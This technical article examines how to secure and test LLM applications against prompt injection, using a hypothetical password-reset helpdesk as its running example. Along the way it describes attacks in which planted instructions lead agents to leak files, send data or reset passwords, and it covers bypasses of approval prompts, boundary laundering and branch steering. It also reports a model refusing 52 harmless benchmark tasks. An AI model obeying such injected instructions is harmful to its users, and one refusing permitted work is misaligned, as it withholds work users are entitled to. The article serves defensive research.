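| Open a web page | The site's name, but not the data in the address | Usually not |
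| Run a long program | The whole program | Only if she can read code and has enough time |

The refund reviewer needs the original image and the sales record rather than the model's verdict. But looking at the source doesn't always reveal an attacker's instructions. In Brave's screenshot attack, they were too faint to notice, and in Zenity's invitation, they were far below the normal text, where few people would scroll. The reviewer should therefore judge the proposed action, with its actual values shown.

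The application also has to ask for confirmation at the right moment. In one version of Zenity's attack, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the file's contents, and in another it never warned her. A confirmation before sending email wouldn't have stopped either version, because Comet sent the data in the address of a web page. It would have had to ask before opening an outside page whose address contained information from a private source.

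The helpdesk can't ask for approval of every action, however. Zhang and colleagues note that a complex browser task may involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls. At five seconds each, approving 100 calls would take more than eight minutes, and many users would soon stop reading the requests. The helpdesk should therefore ask for approval of password resets but not document searches, and use permissions to limit the searches.

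Attackers can also bypass some approval controls. Zenity reports that an attack on Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, worked even in a mode that asks before acting. Trail of Bits bypassed human approval for system commands on three agent platforms. Other safeguards protect only users who turn them on. The Decoder reports that some of the fixes made after Zenity's 1Password finding were optional, so the default settings remained exposed.

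A tester can check the helpdesk's approval button by having the stub describe one action while requesting another. The screen should show the requested action, so ordinary code has to take the details from the tool call. The tester then presses "refuse" and confirms that nothing happens. In the last test, the tester approves a request and has the stub change its values before the tool runs. The application should reject the changed call and ask for approval again.

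## Which repairs remove a design flaw, and what do they cost?

The worst flaw in the helpdesk assistant is that a stranger's email can cause a password reset. Suppose the company adds a system prompt instruction to ignore requests in email and adjusts a filter to catch the tester's message. The same message would then fail, but the reset tool would still run whenever the model called it, so a differently worded email might work. A redesign would keep a fooled model from resetting anything, although the model would be just as easy to fool.

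### Retesting as if the attacker controlled the model

The retest should start from MATA's assumption that the model obeys the attacker. The tester replaces each model with the stub, makes the stub output every harmful call and answer found in the first test, and records which ones still take effect. The tester can't tell a patch from a redesign by repeating the old attack, because the attack fails after both.

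Let *H* be the set of harms the application would carry out if the model asked for them, and *pₕ* the chance that one attempt gets the model to ask for harm *h*. By the earlier formula for *n* independent attempts, the chance that *h* happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − *pₕ*)ⁿ if *h* is in *H*, and 0 if it is not

A patch lowers *pₕ*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while a redesign removes *h* from *H*. If a patch cuts *pₕ* from 0.5% to 0.05%, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails still has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 99%.

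Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several patches in *AgentDyn*, using 560 attacks against shopping, GitHub and everyday office tasks. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time without a defence. Repeating the user's request after every tool call reduced that to 31.2%, and marking outside text with special delimiters reduced it to 27.6%. The PromptGuard 2 filter reduced it to 27.2%, but it discarded the whole tool result whenever it detected a possible injection, so the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without the filter.

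A patch can still be worth applying on the day of the report, since a redesign may take weeks. But the company should keep the finding open until the stub test passes.

### Tying tools to the user and to the text already read

Trust binding has two forms. In the first, which Brauchler calls pinning, the tool takes the account name from the login session. In the second, proxying, the tool acts through the user's own session, so the password system itself checks her rights. Proxying is safer for the helpdesk because the reset tool doesn't need credentials that work for every account, so a bug in the tool can't expose any.

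Binding doesn't stop a planted instruction from resetting the reader's own password. To prevent that, Brauchler recommends dynamic capability shifting, which uses code to enforce the earlier rule about the least trusted input. Before each model call, the application offers the model only the tools that everyone with text in the context window is allowed to use, so it removes the reset tool once an outside email enters the conversation.

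This takes little work to build if the application already records who wrote each part of the prompt. But it can irritate users. An employee who asks about a supplier's email would find later that the same chat can't reset her password. Brauchler's remedy is to replace the untrusted text with a fixed placeholder. The application also has to replace the model's summary of the email, since the summary may repeat the attacker's instructions.

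### Splitting the work between models

With the gatekeeper pattern, the model that can call sensitive tools never receives untrusted text in the first place. NCC Group considers it probably the easiest of its patterns to implement. A request to summarise an email goes through these steps:

1. The user-facing model reads the employee's request and outputs a call to a summary function.
2. Ordinary code sends the email to a data-facing model, which has no sensitive tools and ideally none at all.
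3. The code combines the outputs of the two models and displays the result.
4. In later calls to the user-facing model, the code puts a placeholder where the summary would be.

One model can do both jobs as long as each call gets its own text and tools, so the company doesn't need to rent two.

An orchestration tree extends this to many tasks. A root model, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and a list of recently used tasks, then chooses a leaf. Each leaf is a model call with one narrow purpose, such as reading weather data or changing a user's profile. If choosing the right leaf requires extra data, such as a list of the company's services, a branch model can read that data and choose among its own leaves. Data passes only down the tree, so the orchestrator never receives a leaf's output, and a poisoned service description might mislead one branch but couldn't reach the root.

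NCC Group adds that a leaf may have several functions only if they all work on data with the same level of trust. For example, a leaf that reads text from the public should not also be able to change fields that only the logged-in user may edit.

In a state machine, the application moves between modes and offers only the current mode's tools. A helpdesk chat might begin in a general mode, switch to a password mode when the employee mentions her login, and return afterwards. NCC Group describes three ways to stop attackers from exploiting these switches through outside text. The application can choose the next mode from the user's words alone. It can let other text influence the choice, but give each sensitive mode a clean context window and require fresh input from the user. Or it can run a separate orchestration tree in each mode.

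NCC Group thinks state machines suit products with many loosely related functions, such as IT support. But users can't see the modes, so if an employee asks about a printer while the assistant is in password mode, it may not be able to help until it changes mode. Large state machines also become hard to debug.

### Passing values instead of text

Sometimes the trusted model needs information from the untrusted text. NCC Group's rule is to pass that information as a type that can't contain an instruction, such as a number, a choice from a fixed list or an identifier. In Brauchler's example, a shopper says she needs a raincoat. A model without purchasing rights reads strangers' reviews and recommends coat number 33. The model that can make purchases receives only the identifier, and the shopper confirms the purchase.

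Ordinary code, not a second model, has to check the value, because a hijacked model could output a sentence labeled as a number. A choice among twelve categories conveys about 3.6 bits of information (log₂ 12), far too little for an instruction. But the attacker can still choose the category, so if one of the twelve triggers a password reset, the type check won't stop the attacker from triggering it.

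### The helpdesk assistant before and after

The redesign uses four separate model calls. Only the request model, which handles the conversation with the employee, can call tools. A separate document model answers questions from retrieved passages, because any employee can plant text in those passages. A mail model summarises one email at a time, and a sorting model puts each incoming email into one of twelve categories so that ordinary code can open a ticket.

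Suppose an employee asks what a supplier's latest email said, then says her expenses password has stopped working and asks for a reset. The table shows what the models have received by that point.

| Item | Before: the single model | After: request model | After: mail model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's messages | Full text | Full text | None |
| Supplier's email | Full text | None | Full text |
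| Summary of the email | Full text | A placeholder with the email's number | Writes it |
| Company documents | Full text | None; the document model reads them | None |
| Reset tool | Works for any account | Works for the employee's own account once she presses a button | None |
| Reset link | Full text | None; code adds it to the page | None |

If a stranger's email tells the assistant to reset a password, the sorting model may follow the instruction and output a reset command. The code rejects the command because it isn't one of the twelve categories. When the employee later asks for a summary, the mail model may also output the command, but the page displays it as plain text. The request model never receives the email, so the email can't cause it to request a reset.

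For the retest, the tester substitutes the stub for the sorting, document and mail models and has it output a password reset command in each position. None of these commands should have any effect. When the stub replaces the request model, the tester should be able to make an unexpected button appear for resetting the employee's own password, but not trigger the reset itself.

The main loss is that the assistant can no longer handle requests in which an email decides what it does. An employee can't tell it to "do what the supplier asks", because the request model, which can act, doesn't receive the text of the supplier's email. She has to read the summary and say what she wants. She can still have the email attached to a ticket, since the request model can refer to it by number. Each follow-up question about an email has to be sent to the mail model in a new call, and the company pays for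 the extra calls.

The company could restore some of the lost functionality by letting the mail model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email reports a locked account. A stranger could then make the reset button appear by falsely claiming to be locked out. The design would still depend on the employee to refuse the reset, so a helpdesk is probably better off without the feature.

### Do the patterns "completely mitigate" injection?

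According to the announcement of Brauchler's talk, his team found patterns and validation strategies that "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks". In its own, more cautious description, NCC Group says the patterns stop whole classes of vulnerability when developers implement them properly, and it names several weaknesses.

The most serious problem is that the gatekeeper and the orchestration tree both depend on a top model that reads no attacker-controlled data. If an attacker controls any data that the orchestrator reads, they can misuse every function below it, and the application is effectively as exposed as one with a single model. In the helpdesk, an attacker's text could get in through an employee's display name, a file name or a tool's error message. If the request model chooses emails from a list of subject lines, any sender can put text into its input. The employee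 may also paste a suspicious email into the chat to ask whether it is genuine.

The nonsense-word test can reveal such leaks into the request model's context window, but it can't detect an email that somebody pastes in after the test. So the button and the login session matter, because they limit the harm even when the request model has gone wrong.

Leaves also cause problems when they depend on each other's results. NCC Group warns that passing data from one leaf to another can create severe risk, and that every exception requires ongoing maintenance. For example, a ticket leaf that receives the mail leaf's summary is exposed to a stranger's text even though it has no access to the mailbox.

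NCC Group also accepts that an injection can still produce an incorrect summary or suggest the wrong quantity to buy. It has published no success rates for the patterns and no figures on lost tasks. "Completely" is therefore fair only for a particular action that the code makes impossible, such as resetting a colleague's password from an email, and not for injection in general, because the attacker can still influence what the user reads.

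### Six patterns from researchers

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for specific applications. They describe six design patterns and, for most of them, what an attacker can still do.

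| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Choose the wrong listed action, if the injection is in the user's own message |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
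| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a limited value, such as yes or no | Get that one document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and refers to outside data by placeholder, while a quarantined model without tools reads it | Falsify the data behind the placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the data that the program handles |
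| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Distort the search or query made from that message |

The helpdesk redesign mostly follows the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, and the sorting model works like one step of map-reduce.

One of the paper's ten case studies is an email and calendar assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make it only slightly less useful, because an email shouldn't normally decide which actions the assistant takes. They also describe an attack that a fixed plan doesn't stop. When a user asks for a reply to the attacker's message, hidden text in that message makes the assistant look up confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Every action is in the plan, and the reply goes to the recipient the user intended. The case studies are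 reasoned assessments rather than experiments, so measurements of lost usefulness have to come from other sources.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to close that gap. It combines the dual LLM pattern with a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL using the example of a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

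The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the channel's messages, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the message there. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from a tagged value inherits its tags.

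A planted instruction in the channel can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. A policy might block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source.

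*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs at all. It converts the program into a model of every path it could take and tests that model against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. A rule for the helpdesk could be:

**AG**(call_reset ⇒ account_trusted)

**AG** means "on every path, always", so the rule requires the account name to come from a trusted source whenever the program calls the reset tool. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. Rules can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the assistant closes or escalates each ticket it opens. The check assumes loops can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

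The tracking itself can miss some flows of secret data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program runs a line that changes it. If a program leaves the variable unchanged exactly when a secret condition is true, the unmarked value reveals the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the tracking, which can leak one bit per retry. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a smaller language built for security, because Python's flexibility makes such flows hard to analyse. Garby and colleagues built one, with machine-checked proofs about its interpreter.

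### When one protected agent instructs another

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested several agents working together, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information on job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent's planner never read it, but its program pasted the summary, which carried the instruction, into the request it sent to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

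Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, which is the danger NCC Group describes for leaves that exchange data. Multi-CaMeL, the repair from Peters-Gill and colleagues, splits each call between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which the planner can use only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's result.

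The cost was measured on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Its tools were split among several agents, and each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks with multi-CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
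| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |

The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks. It refused the other 52 even though they were harmless, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Across all five models in the study, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering.

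The newer models lost fewer tasks, presumably because they write better programs. They also had the least to gain from the protection on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks with the protection, though no attack had succeeded against it without the protection. The protection could still help against other attacks, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, while people in the Gray Swan contest could adapt theirs and beat every model they faced. The benchmark therefore measures the loss of completed tasks better than the gain in security.

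The drop in performance also varies by task. On industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score from 88.4% to 67.9%, but GPT-5.5's only from 87.5% to 79.5%. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, worked on this study, though its results don't favor CaMeL.

### What the security policies cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so any drawbacks they measured come from planning in advance. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with and without policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without policies and 37.5% with them.

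Their own agent, Randori, completed 75% of tasks with its checks on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The comparison with CaMeL isn't quite even, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. With so few tasks, the margins of error are also around 20 percentage points or more. Randori lets the planning model declare in advance that a particular piece of outside data may be used in a sensitive action. Without that exception, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

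Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked. Data tracking could prevent this only by blocking all use of the file, which would also block the legitimate payment.

The study also shows why near-perfect scores need careful reading, since only 47 of its 144 combinations of task and attack really test the policies. In the other 97, the attack needed a tool or file that a legitimate plan for the user's task would never include, and planning before reading outside data is usually enough to defeat such attacks. In one exception, CaMeL's planner was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and it wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. Without policies, the attacker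 could then use any of those tools.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful attacks on its agent, CoDA, even by attackers who adapted to it. The researchers gave CoDA ideal policies for each task. A company would have to write its own, and the Randori and CaMeL results suggest that this would be much of the work.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with any of the four main models that Li and colleagues tested, and no attack succeeded. Every AgentDyn task needs the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that requires the customer to log in first, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. AgentDyn's design therefore made CaMeL's score of zero almost inevitable, but the result does show that AgentDojo barely tests this weakness in CaMeL.

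DRIFT, which starts with a plan but lets another model approve changes to it, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. A Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data completed 55% of the tasks, but 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider this kind of training the more practical option for now. A 9% attack success rate would be far too high for a reset tool, though it might be tolerable for an assistant that only drafts text.

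A company can use its logs to estimate what share of requests a fixed-plan design would complete. If a fraction *s* of requests needs a change of plan, and the design completes a fraction *c* of the others, it completes about (1 − *s*)*c* overall. With *s* = 5% and *c* = 84%, that is about 80%. If half the requests need a new plan, it falls to 42%. Code can plan for most helpdesk requests, such as looking up a guide or opening a ticket. A coding agent is at the other extreme, because its next step depends on which test failed.

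Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that agents for open-ended work must be able to change both plans and policies. A fixed plan can fail for harmless reasons, such as a retired web address. A fixed policy can be both too strict and too lenient. If payments may go only to recipients the user has named, the agent can't pay a bill that arrives by email. Because the rule checks the recipient but not the amount, it also allows an overpayment when the user asks the agent to repay Joe for flowers and a malicious web page has inflated the price.

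The position paper proposes letting a model judge changes of plan, provided it receives only a structured description of the change and never the raw outside text. The paper acknowledges that this gives up any formal guarantee, and it includes no test results for the proposal. Chaowei Xiao worked on both this paper and *AgentDyn*, so the two are not independent evidence, though the examples are convincing.

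Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially hard to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent retained at most 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models.

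### Harms that survive the redesign

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that needs no new instruction. A good plan includes a branch for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicks on it and opens the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because false data makes the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose, with harmful results. Policies help little because a click, unlike a call to send money, has no fixed meaning. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, catches only some of these attacks.

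In the redesigned helpdesk, branch steering would mostly put tickets in the wrong category. A false summary is more dangerous, because a stranger's email can lead the mail model to write that the supplier has changed its bank details, or that staff must ring a certain number to keep their accounts. Removing links from the page doesn't remove a phone number. None of the patterns can prevent this, because a summary has to depend on the email, and a deceptive email could mislead a careful human reader too.

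The company can make the lie easier to notice by using ordinary code to show the sender's real address beside the summary, mark the message as external, and open the original on request. It can also limit the harm a mistake can cause. *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), a talk about the payment company Stripe's agent platform, recommends containment, chiefly by controlling where agents can send data and requiring a person to confirm important actions. For the helpdesk, containment would include a finance procedure that forbids accepting new bank details on the basis of an email alone, whether a person or an LLM summarised it.

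## How early can testing start, and does starting early pay?

Penetration testing can mostly be reconciled with shift-left, the practice of doing security work before there is a product, by splitting the test into two jobs. The tester first works out what an attacker would try, where the attack would start and what should stop it, using only a description of the system. Only the second job, carrying out the attack, requires the system itself. A tester could have filled in the helpdesk's source and sink matrix from a whiteboard sketch, and its bottom row would already have shown that a stranger's email could reach the reset tool.

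| Stage | What a tester can do for the helpdesk assistant | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Design diagram | List the harmful paths and write down the tests to run later | Whether the code will follow the design |
| Prototype | Plant invented documents and ask for them from two accounts | How real documents and permissions behave |
| Each code change | Repeat the stub tests and past findings automatically | Attacks that nobody has saved |
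| Release candidate | Run a full penetration test on a copy, combining faults | Differences between the copy and the live system |
| Live system | Repeat the tests with test accounts, and watch the logs | What attackers will think of next |

No stage replaces the later ones. Comet had its audit before launch, and outside researchers still found serious flaws afterwards.

### Test cases from a diagram

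*Towards Architectural Pen Test Case Generation and Attack Surface Analysis* is a research plan for the first stage, by Jafari Sarvejahani at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Testers usually arrive after deployment, when a flaw in the architecture may force developers back to the design, and architects rarely get security feedback while choosing between designs. The plan was to derive test cases from the architecture itself, using threat modelling, LLMs or both.

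In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture*, Jafari, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried using LLMs to derive these test cases from a system's architecture. An abstract penetration test case is a hypothesis about an attack, without a working exploit. It specifies the threat, the type of weakness behind it, the security property at stake, the component where the attacker gets in, the component they want to reach and the connection between the two.

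A program first converts a formal model of the architecture into text. An LLM is then prompted to write one test case for each of five weaknesses from a catalogue of 224. The five all concern authorisation and access control. The LLM is also instructed to use the exact component names, invent nothing and say when information is missing. Finally, a program checks the format of the output.

The three case studies were a bank, a power grid and a factory. In the factory, an outside contractor's technicians are allowed to read a machine's logs only after it has failed. One generated test case described a possible flaw in which the access rule checks the technician's role but ignores the machine's state. The architect can then specify that the rule must check both, and a tester can later try to read the logs while the machine is running normally.

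Experts scored each test case as correct or not and useful or not. The table gives the totals out of 15.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: useful | Gemini 3 Pro: correct | Gemini 3 Pro: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Several | 11 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

Across the six set-ups, 60 of the 90 test cases were correct and 70 were useful. A test case could be useful without being correct, presumably because a mislabelled one can still point an architect to the right component. The abstract highlights the best set-up, at 86% correct and 93% useful. That set-up had only 15 test cases, 13 of them correct, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and the best of six results tends to look better than it is. Giving Gemini several examples instead of one cut its correct answers by more than half. Jafari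 and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Some of the wrong test cases included components that didn't exist or targeted the wrong connection. Others tested the wrong security property or were too vague to check, such as one about unspecified "sensitive operations".

The scoring design was also rather lenient. The experts were practitioners involved in the study, and part of their assessment started from GPT-5.2's verdicts, which covered its own test cases. The prompt named the weaknesses to look for, so the study doesn't measure whether a model would notice a flaw it wasn't told to look for. Nobody ran the test cases against a finished system, and none of the three systems was an LLM application.

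For the helpdesk assistant, such a test case would list the support mailbox as the entry point, the password system as the target and the reset tool as the connection. It would omit the context window, where the email and the tool description meet, even though this is the most important part. The format covers only the two ends of an attack, though Jafari and colleagues say others can extend it. An ordinary component diagram has the same gap, so the company should add the labels from trust-flow tracking before it asks a person or an LLM for test cases.

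Vendors have started selling this kind of review. AWS's *Shift Left or Fall Behind* describes an agent that compares design documents with a company's security requirements and marks each requirement as met, not met, not applicable or impossible to judge from the documents. The last category is sensible because early designs leave a lot out. In 2026, AWS's penetration testing was generally available, but its design review, threat modelling and code review were still previews. AWS claims that its penetration tests deliver findings in hours instead of weeks, but neither announcement gives figures for the flaws the agent misses or its false findings.

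### Planting documents in a prototype

Once a prototype can search documents, a tester can check access control with the marked document described earlier. Jannawar (2026) used this method on a purpose-built chatbot in a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. Jannawar planted ten marker strings in restricted documents, and four appeared in the chatbot's answers: two of four from HR files, one of three from financial records and one of three from executives' messages.

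Those four prove leaks, but the search may have missed the other six. A prototype suits this test because all the documents can be invented, so a leak harms nobody. Jannawar warns that testers must remove the markers before the store goes into production, or the markers may appear in answers to real users.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

A regression test automatically repeats the steps that caused an old failure, to check that a later change hasn't brought it back. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reviewed the code repositories of AI agents and found mostly conventional tests of this kind. Tests for planted instructions and for agents overstepping their permissions were much less systematic.

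*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to tests that can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed. A developer then can't tell whether the repair worked.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) get around this by recording the run that went wrong. Their program saves the input and output of every model call and tool call. In the test, it replays the recorded model output, including the harmful request, but actually runs the repaired tool. This works like the stub test, except that the stub's output comes from a real incident.

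When a test replays a recorded incident, it matters a great deal which parts run for real. Chawla and Koul built six small incidents, including a payment redirected to another account, and compared their method, Chronicle, with one that replays everything. A full replay cannot show whether a repair works, because the recording contains the old tool's harmful result whatever the new code does. It failed both the faulty and the repaired code in all six cases, while Chronicle's test got all six right.

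They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison. Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded harmful action through. But 110 of the changes had no effect on the one input in the recording, so no test built from it could have detected them. A test built from a saved incident therefore protects against that incident recurring and little else. The incidents also used simulated models, so the study doesn't measure how often a real model would make the harmful request.

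### A test for the helpdesk's worst finding

The company saves the tester's email and runs the test on a copy of the assistant with invented accounts. The test automates the earlier stub retest, which checked the code that keeps a stranger's email from resetting a password. It also checks how easily the saved email can make the model write a false summary, since the redesign doesn't prevent that.

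| Check | What runs | Repetitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A stub outputs a reset command in place of the sorting, document and mail models in turn | Once each | Fail if the password system resets anything |
| Button | A stub replaces the request model and asks for a reset that nobody confirms | Once | Fail if the password system resets anything |
| Model | The real sorting model reads the saved email | 100 | Pass if it outputs a reset command 0 or 1 times, fail at 10 or more, otherwise inconclusive |

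The test checks the password system's log because the chat answer may be wrong about what happened. The test fails if even one reset occurs, including during the 100 model runs, because the code is supposed to make a reset impossible.

The thresholds in the last row assume that the company will accept the sorting model being fooled in up to 5% of runs. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of at most one reset command in 100 runs would be:

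0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%

So a model at the limit would rarely pass by luck. It would also rarely fail outright, because it would produce ten or more commands in about 2.8% of batches. A new model with a 15% rate would fail about 94% of the time.

Bhardwaj (2026) proposes the third verdict in *AgentAssay*, arguing that a test with too few runs to decide should be reported as undecided. Even a good model will sometimes get this verdict. With a true rate of 1%, the sorting model would pass only about 74% of the time and otherwise need more runs. Adding runs until the test passes would defeat its purpose, so Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which sets its stopping rules in advance and accounts for checking the results repeatedly. In his experiments, it needed 78% fewer runs.

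How often a company can do this depends on the cost. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time. But his own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and the cost of sorting one email is much closer to that. The code checks cost almost nothing, since Chawla and Koul's whole suite ran in under four milliseconds. A company can therefore run them on every code change and keep the 100 model runs per scenario for changes that could affect the model's behaviour.

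| Change | Example | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version or different settings | The 100 model runs for every saved attack |
| Prompt | An edited template or a new inserted value | The same, plus nonsense words to trace each source |
| Document source | A connector to another system, or a changed access rule | The marked document, from two accounts |
| Tool | A new function or wider permissions | The stub, with every harmful call the tool now accepts |

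The company should test an upgraded model even when it is better overall. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared the security of code that successive models wrote, and found GPT-5.6 Luna's code less secure than GPT-5 mini's in most of 16 categories. Writing secure code differs from resisting planted instructions, but the advice to rerun security checks at every switch applies to both. A provider may also update a model without telling anyone, so the company should run the model check on a schedule too, perhaps weekly.

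Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also recommend new security tests after model updates and changes to the retrieval index. Jannawar's list of triggers covers changes to the system prompt, the document collection and the model version. It leaves out changes to tools, which would matter most for the helpdesk because a wider permission on the reset tool does more damage than any change of wording. Testing after every document change is impractical when employees add documents every day. Testing when a new source or access rule is added is more practical, with scheduled tests to cover other document changes.

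### What automated pipelines have achieved

Jannawar built AegisLLM, a program to run tests that a chatbot must pass before release. It sends the chatbot 279 attack prompts, and a second model judges the responses. Human reviewers agreed with that judge on 94.5% of 91 sampled responses, which is good enough for sorting results before a person looks at them.

The detection figures are harder to use. The thesis reports that 39.8% of the prompts exposed a weakness in a basic chatbot and 13.6% in one with a stricter system prompt. Both percentages are out of all 279 prompts, but 82 of those were only for the version with a document store. Counting only the 197 that applied, the rates are about 56% and 19%. For the document-store version, the counts for the three verdicts add up to only 99 responses, and the text describes many of the results as "expected". Relying on the exact numbers would be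 unwise, but the drop between the first two chatbots is large enough to be believable.

AegisLLM can also evolve its prompts by keeping and rewording those that get furthest. This succeeded against all three chatbots within five rounds. The fixed library had already found weaknesses in all three, according to the thesis's tables, although the thesis describes them as having resisted the whole library. Each chatbot also had only one run.

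*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for the same idea. It tested nine set-ups with an LLM attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When the application's own code checked the responses, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A saved email will therefore become less useful as a test of the model, though the stub test won't, so testers should add newly written attacks at each full test.

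A gate like AegisLLM can also miss excessive agency, because it checks what the chatbot writes and, as Jannawar acknowledges, the problem shows up only where someone has logged the tool calls. An assistant that refuses a reset in the chat but carries it out anyway would pass. The gate's logs need protection too, since they list attacks that work.

### A retailer's chatbot before launch

Kroll describes one case from the release-candidate stage. A retailer had hired another company to build a chatbot that connects to Salesforce, where the retailer keeps its customer records. The retailer wanted the bot to stick to the retailer's product information, stay on topic and pass angry customers to a person. Kroll was helping to test the guardrails and find gaps in the retailer's requirements and threat modelling before launch. The work was still under way in May 2026, and Kroll had published no findings.

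Kroll's interest in the requirements makes sense, because a builder can't be expected to enforce a rule that its client never wrote down. The goals Kroll lists are mostly about what the bot says. With the Salesforce connection, the buyer also needs to know whether the bot can open every customer's record or only that of the customer in the chat. The buyer can find this out before launch by testing with two invented customers, provided the contract lets its testers attack the bot and see the connection's permissions. The contract also needs to specify who pays for a redesign if the test shows that one is needed. After launch, the buyer has less leverage over the builder, and the database contains real customers' records.

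### The claim that late repairs cost a hundred times more

The usual argument for starting early is that it saves money. Many articles state that a defect costs up to 100 times as much to fix once the software is in use as it does at the start, and they often credit the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. According to Slashdot, a successful 1987 textbook by Roger Pressman gave the ratios and cited the institute's course notes, and later authors cited Pressman. *Rubric*, an online note on the figures, concludes that the institute was a corporate training programme and that any project data behind the ratios date from 1981 at the latest, and possibly from 1967.

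Other versions of the claim are no sounder. One programming author reprinted a table in which an architecture defect costs 15 times as much to fix during system testing. After looking into it, the author called the table "completely false" in *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development* on sicpers.info.

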